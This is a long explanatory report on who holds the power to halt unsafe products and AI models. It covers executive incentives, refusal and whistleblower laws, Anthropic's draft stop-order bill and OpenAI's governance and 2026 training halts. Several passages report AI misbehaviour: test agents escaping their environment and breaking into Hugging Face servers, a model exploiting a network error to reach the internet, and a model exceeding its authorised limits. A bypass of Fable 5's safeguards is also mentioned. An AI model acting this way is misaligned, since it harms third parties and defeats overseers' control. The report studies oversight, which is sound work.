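Executive pay creates pressure even at a firm with plenty of money. A stock option lets a chief executive buy shares later at today's price. Suppose that price is $100, and a hurried product launch has an even chance of taking the shares to $130 or to $60. A shareholder loses an average of $5 per share. An executive with an option gains $30 per share if the launch succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, because he does not use the option, so his average gain is $15. According to Gilroy (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, boards grant options partly to encourage risk-taking, because they assume that chief executives are otherwise too cautious when their own jobs and reputations are at stake.

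Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak tested whether stock options are also associated with unsafe products. They studied firms in two industries regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, each with at least $10 million in sales and in assets, according to Public Citizen. They compared the percentage of a chief executive's pay that came from options over two years with the firm's recalls the following year. An increase from 25% to 75% was associated with a 35% higher probability of a recall, according to the press report quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016). The association was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives, NC State noted.

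This effect is larger than most of the others, but the evidence that options cause it is weaker. Boards decide who gets options, and a board planning a series of risky new products might grant more options and would also expect more recalls. The result also may not hold outside those two industries. Wowak himself said that options are not "always the culprit", according to Mendoza School of Business' *New study found correlation between executive stock options and product safety*.

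Recalls are also an ambiguous measure of safety, because each one requires someone to decide to halt a product already on sale. That decision can harm a manager's career and the firm's finances, as Today's Medical Developments (2018) reported of medical devices. A firm with many recalls may make worse products, or its engineers may find it easier to act on defects.

This objection probably strengthens the finding on debt. An indebted firm has a strong reason to avoid the expense of a recall, so if it still recalls more products, those products probably have more defects. The objection is more serious for the finding on options, because an executive who loses little when the share price falls also has less reason to resist a recall.

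### If accidents are expensive, why save on safety?

Injuries cost firms money through lost production, insurance and the higher wages that people want for dangerous work. Cohn and Wardlaw put the cost at very roughly $100,000 per injury. They also found that a firm's value was about 6% lower after a one-standard-deviation rise in its injury rate, though bad management could explain some of that. On these figures, a rational firm should hesitate to cut spending on safety. Some economists also argue that debt generally makes managers more disciplined. An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at indebted firms, but it was small and counted violations instead of injuries.

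Other evidence suggests that financial oversight can help. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that firms followed by more analysts had lower injury rates and discussed safety more on calls with investors. UCLA Anderson Review described research in which workplaces became safer in the two years after private-equity firms bought the companies that owned them, even though such buyers usually borrow heavily. The acquired companies no longer had quarterly forecasts to meet, and they wanted a clean record to show the next buyer. Zhang (2025), in *Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility*, found that chief executives with broad management experience improved safety, partly by reducing workloads, and that the effect was larger at firms short of finance.

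Debt and investors do not necessarily make a firm dangerous. The timing of savings and costs seems to matter more, because a firm that cuts safety spending saves money this quarter but may pay for the injuries years later, if at all. A firm desperate for cash may turn down even a safety investment that would pay for itself.

### From injuries to the power to halt

These studies measure injuries, accidents, violations and recalls. They do not record who wanted to stop a job, who was allowed to, or who overruled them. More injuries at an indebted firm could mean that engineers objected and were overruled, or that they kept quiet. It could also mean that the firm had cancelled the inspection that would have shown them a problem. The engineers would then still have the authority to halt work, but it would be of little use. The evidence on spending cuts suggests that this happens.

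Two of the studies that UCLA Anderson Review described are more relevant to the question. In one, employees made more safety complaints where unemployment benefits were higher, presumably because they had less to lose if they were fired. In the other, workplaces that were easy to reach from headquarters normally had fewer violations, but the pattern reversed when managers were under pressure to meet earnings expectations. Senior managers who can easily visit a site can use that access to enforce safety rules or to press people to ignore them. As an illustration of such pressure, McVay described a manager telling workers to restart a machine that is out of use because it is unsafe, but nobody has counted how often this happens.

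It is reasonable to infer that engineers have less authority in practice to stop a product when a firm is short of cash or just short of a target, even if the written rules stay the same. An auditor checking whether engineers could use that authority would learn most from the last weeks before a deadline the firm could only just meet.

These averages do not show what caused any particular accident. If injuries are 12% more common at firms that just meet their forecasts, and pressure causes all of the difference, it accounts for only about one in nine injuries at those firms. An average over thousands of ordinary workplaces also cannot show how managers behave when a single decision is worth a very large sum, as the decision about simulator training was at Boeing.

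## Laws on who may order a stop and who is protected for refusing

An employer short of money can keep its stop-work policy and still punish the people who use it. Legislators have tried to limit this by letting workers refuse dangerous tasks, protecting employees who report dangers, and giving public authorities the power to order a stop. These laws do more to protect workers' own safety, or their claims to compensation, than to stop a product that endangers other people.

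### The right to refuse

In July 1974, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, maintenance workers at a Whirlpool appliance factory in Ohio, refused to step onto a wire screen about 20 feet above the floor. A colleague had fallen through the screen to his death less than two weeks earlier. Whirlpool sent the two men home without pay for the rest of the shift and gave them written reprimands. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Labor Department rule that protected their refusal.

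The rule protects a worker only if he reasonably fears death or serious injury, has too little time to get help through official channels, and has asked the employer, where possible, to remove the danger. He can lose his job if a court later finds that he acted unreasonably. The court also pointed out that the rule gave employees no power to make the employer fix the hazard or to clear other people from the area, so Deemer and Cornwell could refuse to go onto the screen but could not stop Whirlpool from sending someone else.

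In Norway and Sweden, safety representatives are employees who act for their colleagues on working conditions. A representative may halt work that puts employees in immediate danger if there is no other way to avert it in time, and is not liable for the lost production. The halt lasts until the state labour inspectorate, which has no production target to meet, decides whether work may continue. On a US offshore platform, by contrast, anyone can stop a job, but someone in the operator's own chain of command can restart it.

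The power to order a stop and the right to refuse dangerous work both protect people at work. A Swedish safety representative could halt the use of an unsafe crane in an aircraft factory, but not the delivery of an aircraft that endangers only its passengers. Thiokol's engineers were in no danger in Utah on the night before Challenger's launch, so a right to refuse dangerous work would not have helped them. An engineer who fears for the public's safety usually has to rely on whistleblower laws.

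### Protection for reporting

| Law | Who can claim | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation law of 2000 | Employees of airlines and their contractors and, since the 2020 act, of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers | Violations of aviation safety rules |
| US nuclear law (Energy Reorganization Act) | Employees of nuclear operators and their contractors | Violations of nuclear safety law; it also protects refusing to take part in one |
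| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Staff of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address critical safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act |
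| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and contractors who work on AI | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger |

An aviation employee who believes his employer has retaliated has 90 days to complain to OSHA, the workplace safety agency, and a nuclear employee has 180 days. The employee must show that his report contributed to the dismissal, though it need not have been the main reason. The employer then loses unless it proves by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed him anyway. OSHA can order the employer to take him back while the case continues. Either side may ask for a full hearing before a Labor Department judge and then appeal. If the department has not decided a nuclear case within a year, the employee can take it to federal court.

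Few employees win, even though this burden of proof favours them. The law professor Richard Moberly studied the first three years of claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a corporate fraud law that borrowed the aviation procedure. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), he found that employees won 3.6% of the cases OSHA decided and 6.5% of those that reached a judge. Many lost on legal points such as missed deadlines. The figures leave out settlements, which may have given some employees a reasonable result, and fraud claims may differ from safety claims. Even so, an engineer deciding whether to speak up would be unwise to count on winning.

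SB 53 covers a small group of people. An engineer who builds a model and notices something alarming may fall outside it, because assessing such risks isn't his job. California's general employment law protects any employee who reports a violation of law or refuses to take part in one. That leaves a gap for the ordinary engineer who reports a serious danger that breaks no rule, and engineers often disagree with managers about exactly this kind of danger. (The regulations did not require the synthetic airspeed system that Curtis Ewbank wanted on the 737 MAX.)

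The EU directive covers many more people, but only if they report a breach of the rules or conduct that defeats the rules' purpose. It also allows them to go public if the authorities do not act in time or the danger is imminent.

The US bill would close much of the gap in California's law, because it covers failures to respond to a danger as well as violations. Senators from both parties introduced it in May 2025. Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Other legislation may still include its ideas, since a broad House draft of June 2026 included whistleblower protections from earlier bills, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*.

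### Why winning a claim does not stop a product

A retaliation claim starts after the employer has punished somebody, and the judge has to decide why the employer did it. The employee's concern about the product has to be reasonable but doesn't have to be correct, and even a correct concern may not protect him if the employer had another good reason to dismiss him. If he wins, he gets his job back or some money, but the judgment doesn't require the company to test, change or withdraw the product.

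The process is also slow. OSHA had not begun to investigate David Lochridge's dismissal from OceanGate when he dropped his complaint after ten months.

Protection can still lead to a halt if a protected employee's report reaches somebody with the authority to order one. Richard Parks's warning about the Three Mile Island crane delayed the lift because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigated the crane separately from his dismissal. An employee protected by SB 53 can report to California's attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But SB 53 gives nobody the power to interrupt a model, as the legal scholar Oren Perez pointed out in *The Law of Stop* (2026).

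### Davis-Besse: the order that the regulator did not issue

A regulator with clear authority to order a halt may still hesitate. In August 2001, after the discovery of dangerous cracks at one nuclear plant, the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors about the metal nozzles that pass through the reactor lid. The plants most at risk had to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or justify waiting. FirstEnergy, the operator of Davis-Besse in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant's refuelling shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by 31 December but never issued it, and instead agreed with the company on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002.

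During that shutdown, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through more than six inches of steel in the lid. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held in the reactor's high-pressure water at that spot.

The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the agency had let the plant run until February largely to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy. He also found that the NRC seemed to require "absolute proof" of a safety problem before it would close a plant, although its legal standard was reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The commission's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed the report and defended the decision as based on safety.

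The NRC's staff had some excuse, since they were worried about cracks and did not know about the cavity. FirstEnergy later admitted that its employees had misled them about earlier inspections of the lid. The order would have exposed the damage only about seven weeks sooner, and no accident happened in those weeks. But the inspector general's finding is still troubling, because the NRC did not own the plant and would have lost no money by closing it. Officials can worry about what their decision will cost a company even when they are independent of its budget. The delay did not save FirstEnergy much, since the plant stayed shut until March 2004.

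### Forty AI instruments, seven with a binding stop

The NRC had the power to order a stop. To find out who has a similar power over AI, Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. Only seven contained a binding provision that let an authority order a halt, obliged a company to carry one out, or required a system to have the means of stopping.

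Those seven laws are the EU's AI Act, a Californian law on labelling AI content, two Chinese measures, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Most provide for stopping a service or someone's use of a system. Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system while it is running.

The EU act requires high-risk AI systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but gives control of it to the system's users, not to any public authority. The European Commission can order the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power concerns a model's availability on the market, so it is poorly suited to a model that its developer uses only internally.

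In Vietnam, the developer must fix, suspend or recall the system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also order a suspension. South Korea lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. Perez doubted that this would work in an emergency, because so many officials share the power and none has an organisation set up to use it. The Deepwater Horizon crew had a similar problem when they could not tell whose permission they needed to disconnect the rig.

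The shortage of legal powers matters most when somebody could stop a harmful system but has no authority to do so. Perez looked for such cases in 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, which two language models classified under rules he had set in advance. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of the incidents. A stop was available in 340 of these. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something needed to carry it out was missing. Perez judged that the missing element was legal or institutional authority in 506 of those cases.

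That result depends heavily on how he classified deepfakes and similar content, which he counted as legal gaps although screening for them reliably is also technically hard. The pattern reversed for "agentic" systems, which carry out many steps with little supervision, as the technical means were missing in 30 of 35 cases. The sample is small, and about half of the 30 were vehicles, but it suggests that a legal power to halt such a system may achieve little unless someone has already built a way to halt it. An agent may run on one company's servers while the model behind it runs on another's, and stopping either leaves the other running.

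### The directive of June 2026

The United States had no law for stopping an AI model when its government forced one off the market. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards on subjects such as hacking and biology. Anthropic had made Mythos 5 available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Three days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

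The directive was an export-control measure that has not been published, and the government has not stated its legal basis. According to Perez, officials cited a demonstrated way around Fable's safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law. Access returned in stages, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the method.

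Outsiders cannot judge whether the halt was justified, because the government has not published its evidence. But the directive was badly suited to the danger that officials described. A method of bypassing safeguards works as well for an American as for a foreigner, and the order stopped Americans from using the model only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign customers. The episode also showed that the government could stop a model within hours without a dedicated law, much faster than through a court case. This was relevant to both sides of the argument over Anthropic's own proposal later that year.

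### Anthropic's draft bill

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a June essay that the government should regulate AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. He wrote that regulators should have the release of unsafe models "blocked or reversed". The company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposed that the government be able to block models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, while avoiding "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power".

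Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill, and the company confirmed it the same day, according to *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* in The Straits Times. The 37-page draft, last edited on 29 September, covered models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Rijo (2026) noted in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that this is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so the draft would have covered more models than the California law does.

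Only the Commerce Department could ask for a stop order under the draft, and it would have to meet several conditions:

- The model must pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
- The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.
- The commerce secretary must personally approve a detailed case and take it to one federal court in Washington.
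- The department must prove that nothing less restrictive would work.

Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, set out the last two conditions and added that an order would expire after 45 days. The department would have to prove its whole case again to renew the order. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or to the independent evaluators who had tested the model.

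### The critics' case

Critics argued that the conditions would make the power almost unusable. Wiblin doubted that a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would count as imminent. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. A break-even calculation needs both the harm from delay and the expected loss from an accident, and the draft includes only the first. Calvin's objection is a little overstated, because the department would already have had to prove an imminent risk of mass harm. But a judge who was unsure of that risk would still have been directed to give the most weight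 to the harm of a halt.

The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosing risks, reporting incidents and independent evaluation. Hashim understood it to also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Wiblin noticed that the clause about state halts was not connected to the part that overrides state law, so states would have kept the power to suspend models under the text as written. He suspected a drafting error, since the clause otherwise had no purpose.

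Hashim compared Anthropic's draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Under their earlier proposal, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a model that an independent verifier found too dangerous, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. Under Anthropic's draft, only one member of the president's cabinet could decide to ask.

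### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the power to halt a model was substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He compared the court procedure with the one for urgent dangers at work, and said the bar could not be so high that nobody ever used the power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the statement in full in his reply, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

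American law offers some support for Cimino's comparison. When Congress wrote the workplace safety law in 1970, it refused to let inspectors close a factory on their own authority and made the Labor Department go to court. But Mowshowitz pointed out that the department can get a temporary order before the employer has had a chance to respond. He wanted the same for AI, with the model taken offline before the dispute is argued. Amodei's comparison with aviation also supports this approach, since the FAA grounded the 737 MAX in 2019 by its own order, without asking a judge.

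thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns. He thought that even someone who took safety seriously might weaken that power if they did not trust the president to use it responsibly. Anthropic had good reason to fear abuse, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its best models in June.

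The draft would have given Anthropic less protection from a hostile president than this argument suggests. CNA reported that the draft barred other federal agencies from halting a model, but Cimino said it did not replace export controls or other national security powers. A president who wanted to hurt the company could presumably have issued another directive like the one in June, while an official with a genuine safety concern would have had to satisfy every condition in the bill. Wiblin's suggestion to let state attorneys general petition the same court addresses both worries better. A judge would still decide between the government and the company, but one reluctant or partisan official could no longer keep the case from being heard.

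The draft improved on earlier proposals by allowing a court to halt a developer's internal use of a dangerous model as well as the model's release. Even Mowshowitz called this a big improvement.

### What Anthropic changed

Within days of the leak, Anthropic promised to revise the draft. Cimino said the new text would make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model. Wiblin replied that requiring a company to have an off switch is different from being able to order its use. Cimino also said it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds for deaths and damage in the conditions for a federal stop order. He offered only to discuss further how much the Commerce Department should have to prove.

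Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One would bar companies from training or deploying more capable models unless their safeguards met a matching standard, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could pass stricter laws.

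This would largely reverse the burden of proof in the October draft. A company whose safeguards had fallen behind would have to wait, so the government would no longer have to show that a catastrophe was imminent. Some critics still thought it too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

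Amodei called his principles "an early outline", and Congress may start from a different text. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that more protective state laws would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Her party takes control of both chambers in January 2027, but the president has dismissed calls to slow AI down, and any bill will need his signature or enough votes to override his veto.

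## OpenAI: who can stop a model, 2023 to 2026

Congress has passed no law on halting AI models, so the decision to hold one back rests largely with the company that built it. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, written rules give that decision to the chief executive, Sam Altman. A committee advises him, and a board can reverse his decisions. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and shelved a planned release. The company can therefore halt a model when its leaders want to, but it is much less certain that anyone could do so against their wishes.

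### Who decides under OpenAI's rules

OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023. It proposed a matrix recording a model's risk in each of several areas, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), kept only the top two risk levels. Both concern severe harm, which means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model is "High" if it makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, for instance by helping a novice produce a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing such a model. A model is "Critical" if it opens a new route to severe harm, and it needs safeguards even during development.

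Before a release, staff test the model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. If the model has reached a threshold, the group also assesses the safeguards. It can then recommend release, or ask for more tests or stronger safeguards.

| | What they can do | Can they block a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee | Report a suspected breach of the framework; ask for a summary of the test results and the group's advice | No |
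| Safety Advisory Group | Judge the model's risk level and its safeguards; recommend what to do | No |
| Chief executive, or a delegate | Make the final decision and accept any remaining risk | Yes |
| Board | Review that decision and reverse it | Yes |

Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group cannot "filibuster", and the company's leaders can decide without it. Those leaders also appoint the group's members and chair, for a year at a time. NASA's technical authorities have a stronger position, because a manager needs their agreement before accepting a risk to the crew, whereas an OpenAI engineer can only advise.

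The right to see a summary of the group's advice still has some value. Four senior NASA officials said they never learned that Thiokol's engineers had opposed Challenger's launch. At OpenAI, any employee who asks should be able to find out whether the group advised against a release, although the company can limit what it shares if the information is sensitive.

People have also moved in and out of the senior safety jobs quickly. OpenAI reassigned its first head of preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024, and his successor had left the post by April 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A spokesperson told the newsletter that rotating the advisory group's leadership balanced continuity with fresh perspectives, but a chair who needs reappointment after a year has a reason not to displease the person who decides.

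The framework requires OpenAI to stop developing any model that reaches the Critical level until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This rule leaves room for discretion, because the advisory group decides by "holistic judgment" whether a model has reached that level, the chief executive has the final say, and OpenAI writes the standard. The company may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

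In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework says that OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it leaves the decision with the same people. The promise has some legal force because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, though OpenAI still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

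The board's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest formal power to halt a model. Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring on terms that let the committee stop a release even if the risk thresholds would allow it. The committee can use that power only if the board can make the chief executive obey, and an earlier board failed to remove him.

### The board crisis of November 2023

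On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board ran the non-profit that controlled the company, and its legal duty was to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. Four of the six directors made the decision, and nobody seriously disputed their right to make it.

The directors could not make anyone work for Altman's replacement, though. Within a few days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, signed it too, although he had voted to dismiss Altman.

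Microsoft made the employees' threat to quit credible by offering Altman a job and saying it would hire the staff who wanted to follow him, so they could expect similar work soon after leaving. It had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board. Many employees also had a lot of money at stake. Investors had been preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt.

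The directors could have let the staff leave. Helen Toner, one of the four who had dismissed Altman, reportedly told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. But most of the same people would then have built similar models at Microsoft, outside the non-profit's control, so letting them leave would probably have done little for safety. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors left the board.

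A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for the new board concluded in March 2024 that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Her account makes the distinction between trust and safety less clear, because a board that cannot rely on what the chief executive tells it cannot judge whether a model is safe.

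Staff would find a delayed release much easier to accept than the loss of their chief executive, and many of them might support it. If Altman refused to accept the delay, however, the board's last resort would be to dismiss him again, and both sides know that he was reinstated after the board dismissed him in 2023. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority that year, while the staff and Microsoft had much of the real authority.

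### Hurried tests and exit agreements, 2024

A company can weaken a safety review by leaving too little time for it, without overruling anyone. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date in May. The newspaper's unnamed sources said staff received invitations to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch was stressful for its teams. In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned further reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

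None of this shows that GPT-4o was unsafe, but a one-week review is unlikely to find a problem that takes a month to investigate. A tester who wanted more time would have had to ask for a delay before having the evidence to justify it. Columbia's engineers were in the same position when they asked for photographs.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned over safety after losing confidence in the company, refused to sign. He said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

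After the report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company dropped it and released most former employees from their promises. Even if OpenAI never enforced the clause, it gave people a strong reason to keep quiet. An engineer overruled by managers can often only resign and explain why, and at OpenAI an engineer who did so could have lost earned shares as well as the job.

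### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) recounts that the agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information they needed for a task. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers a week after the attack ended, on 20 July.

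OpenAI seems not to have known what its agents were doing, so giving engineers more authority to halt the test would have made little difference. Its rules also dealt mainly with releases, but the agents caused harm during testing, before anyone had to decide whether to release the model.

### The halts of 2026

| Halt | Evidence that prompted it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Training to prepare the latest models for release, announced on 18 August | The Hugging Face incident | After two weeks |
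| The largest planned training run, August | Doubts about whether safeguards were keeping up with the models | OpenAI went ahead on 28 August |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models, September | A model in training got past network restrictions | After 11 days, on 1 October |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests | OpenAI shelved the release |

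Press accounts attribute these decisions to OpenAI as a company. They do not identify who ordered or ended each halt, or report what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended. Under the framework, both decisions belonged to Altman or his delegate.

The August halts came as OpenAI faced the rule about Critical models for the first time. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It put its largest planned training run on hold while it strengthened safeguards and prepared another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra the company's first Critical model. Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model but restricted its most powerful cyber abilities to a small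 group.

The 2025 version had said OpenAI expected to update the rules before any model became Critical, so revising them at that point was not necessarily an evasion. The rule probably slowed the company down. But OpenAI itself had to judge whether Astra was Critical, write the standard for continuing and decide whether it had met that standard, and no outsider had to agree at any step.

OpenAI stopped much faster in September than it had in July. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, drawing on the company's account, reports that a research model in training exploited a network configuration error on 20 September to gain limited internet access, and that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает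 ИИ-модель*. An 11-day halt ending on 1 October would have begun on 20 September, the day of the incident, which suggests that OpenAI noticed almost at once.

OpenAI had said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. This put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to resume, but the company only had to convince itself, not an outside inspectorate as in Norway and Sweden.

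The cost of these pauses is hard to estimate. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that at the end of November OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for binding standards for every developer, but it gives no figure. A pause in training delays future models but leaves existing ones on sale, so the 11-day pause probably cost OpenAI less than shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had been about to sell.

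The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which The Wall Street Journal first reported, is also the best evidence that OpenAI's safety tests can block a product. A poor test result was enough to stop it, whereas the training pauses followed break-ins or escapes, and the July attack was public and embarrassing. But OpenAI's leaders accepted the result, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if they had disagreed with the testers.

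### Safety cases and stopping a job

On 28 September, while training was still on hold, OpenAI proposed a stricter burden of proof in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally each document would be a "safety case", an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. British offshore operators have had to write safety cases since the reforms that followed Piper Alpha. OpenAI called safety cases a goal, and admitted it could not yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

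In November OpenAI extended this approach to every stage of a model's life. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate protections for research, internal deployment and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The earlier reviews matter because a model can do harm long before its release, as the agents did in July.

Such a review could let engineers hold back a model, since one without an approved safety case would have to wait. But this would work only if the reviewers could refuse approval when the chief executive wants to go ahead. They cannot do so under the 2025 framework, which says he makes "all final decisions", unless the version that OpenAI was preparing in August changes this.

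Researchers have more power over individual experiments. OpenAI's new Control Room system lets a researcher or an automated monitor stop a running research job within 35 seconds, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. This resembles stop-work authority on an oil platform, since a mistaken stop wastes only some computing time. OpenAI has not said how many jobs the system has stopped or how many stops were false alarms, so outsiders cannot tell whether staff use it.

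### Three dismissals on 1 October

On the day training resumed, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They had worked on monitoring the company's models, and Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation.

In September a news article described a feature of Astra's design that improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI opened an inquiry because it suspected the three safety researchers of passing design details to an outside safety researcher, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging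 app, and found that some of the chats had been set to delete themselves. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported that about a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

OpenAI said that day that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. On 9 October the company added that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described, and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". In the same statement, quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI praised the three for their willingness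 to challenge ideas.

In an open letter published the day before, the researchers denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the working norms of the time. They said their contact with outsiders had taken place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", as quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

They gave different accounts of what OpenAI held against each of them:

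- Korbak said he was told it was how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Talking to METR, he said, was his job.
- Wang said it was her access to an executive's email, which she had received for recruiting. She had opened a confidential message by accident and told the executive soon afterwards, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*.
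- Balesni said he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

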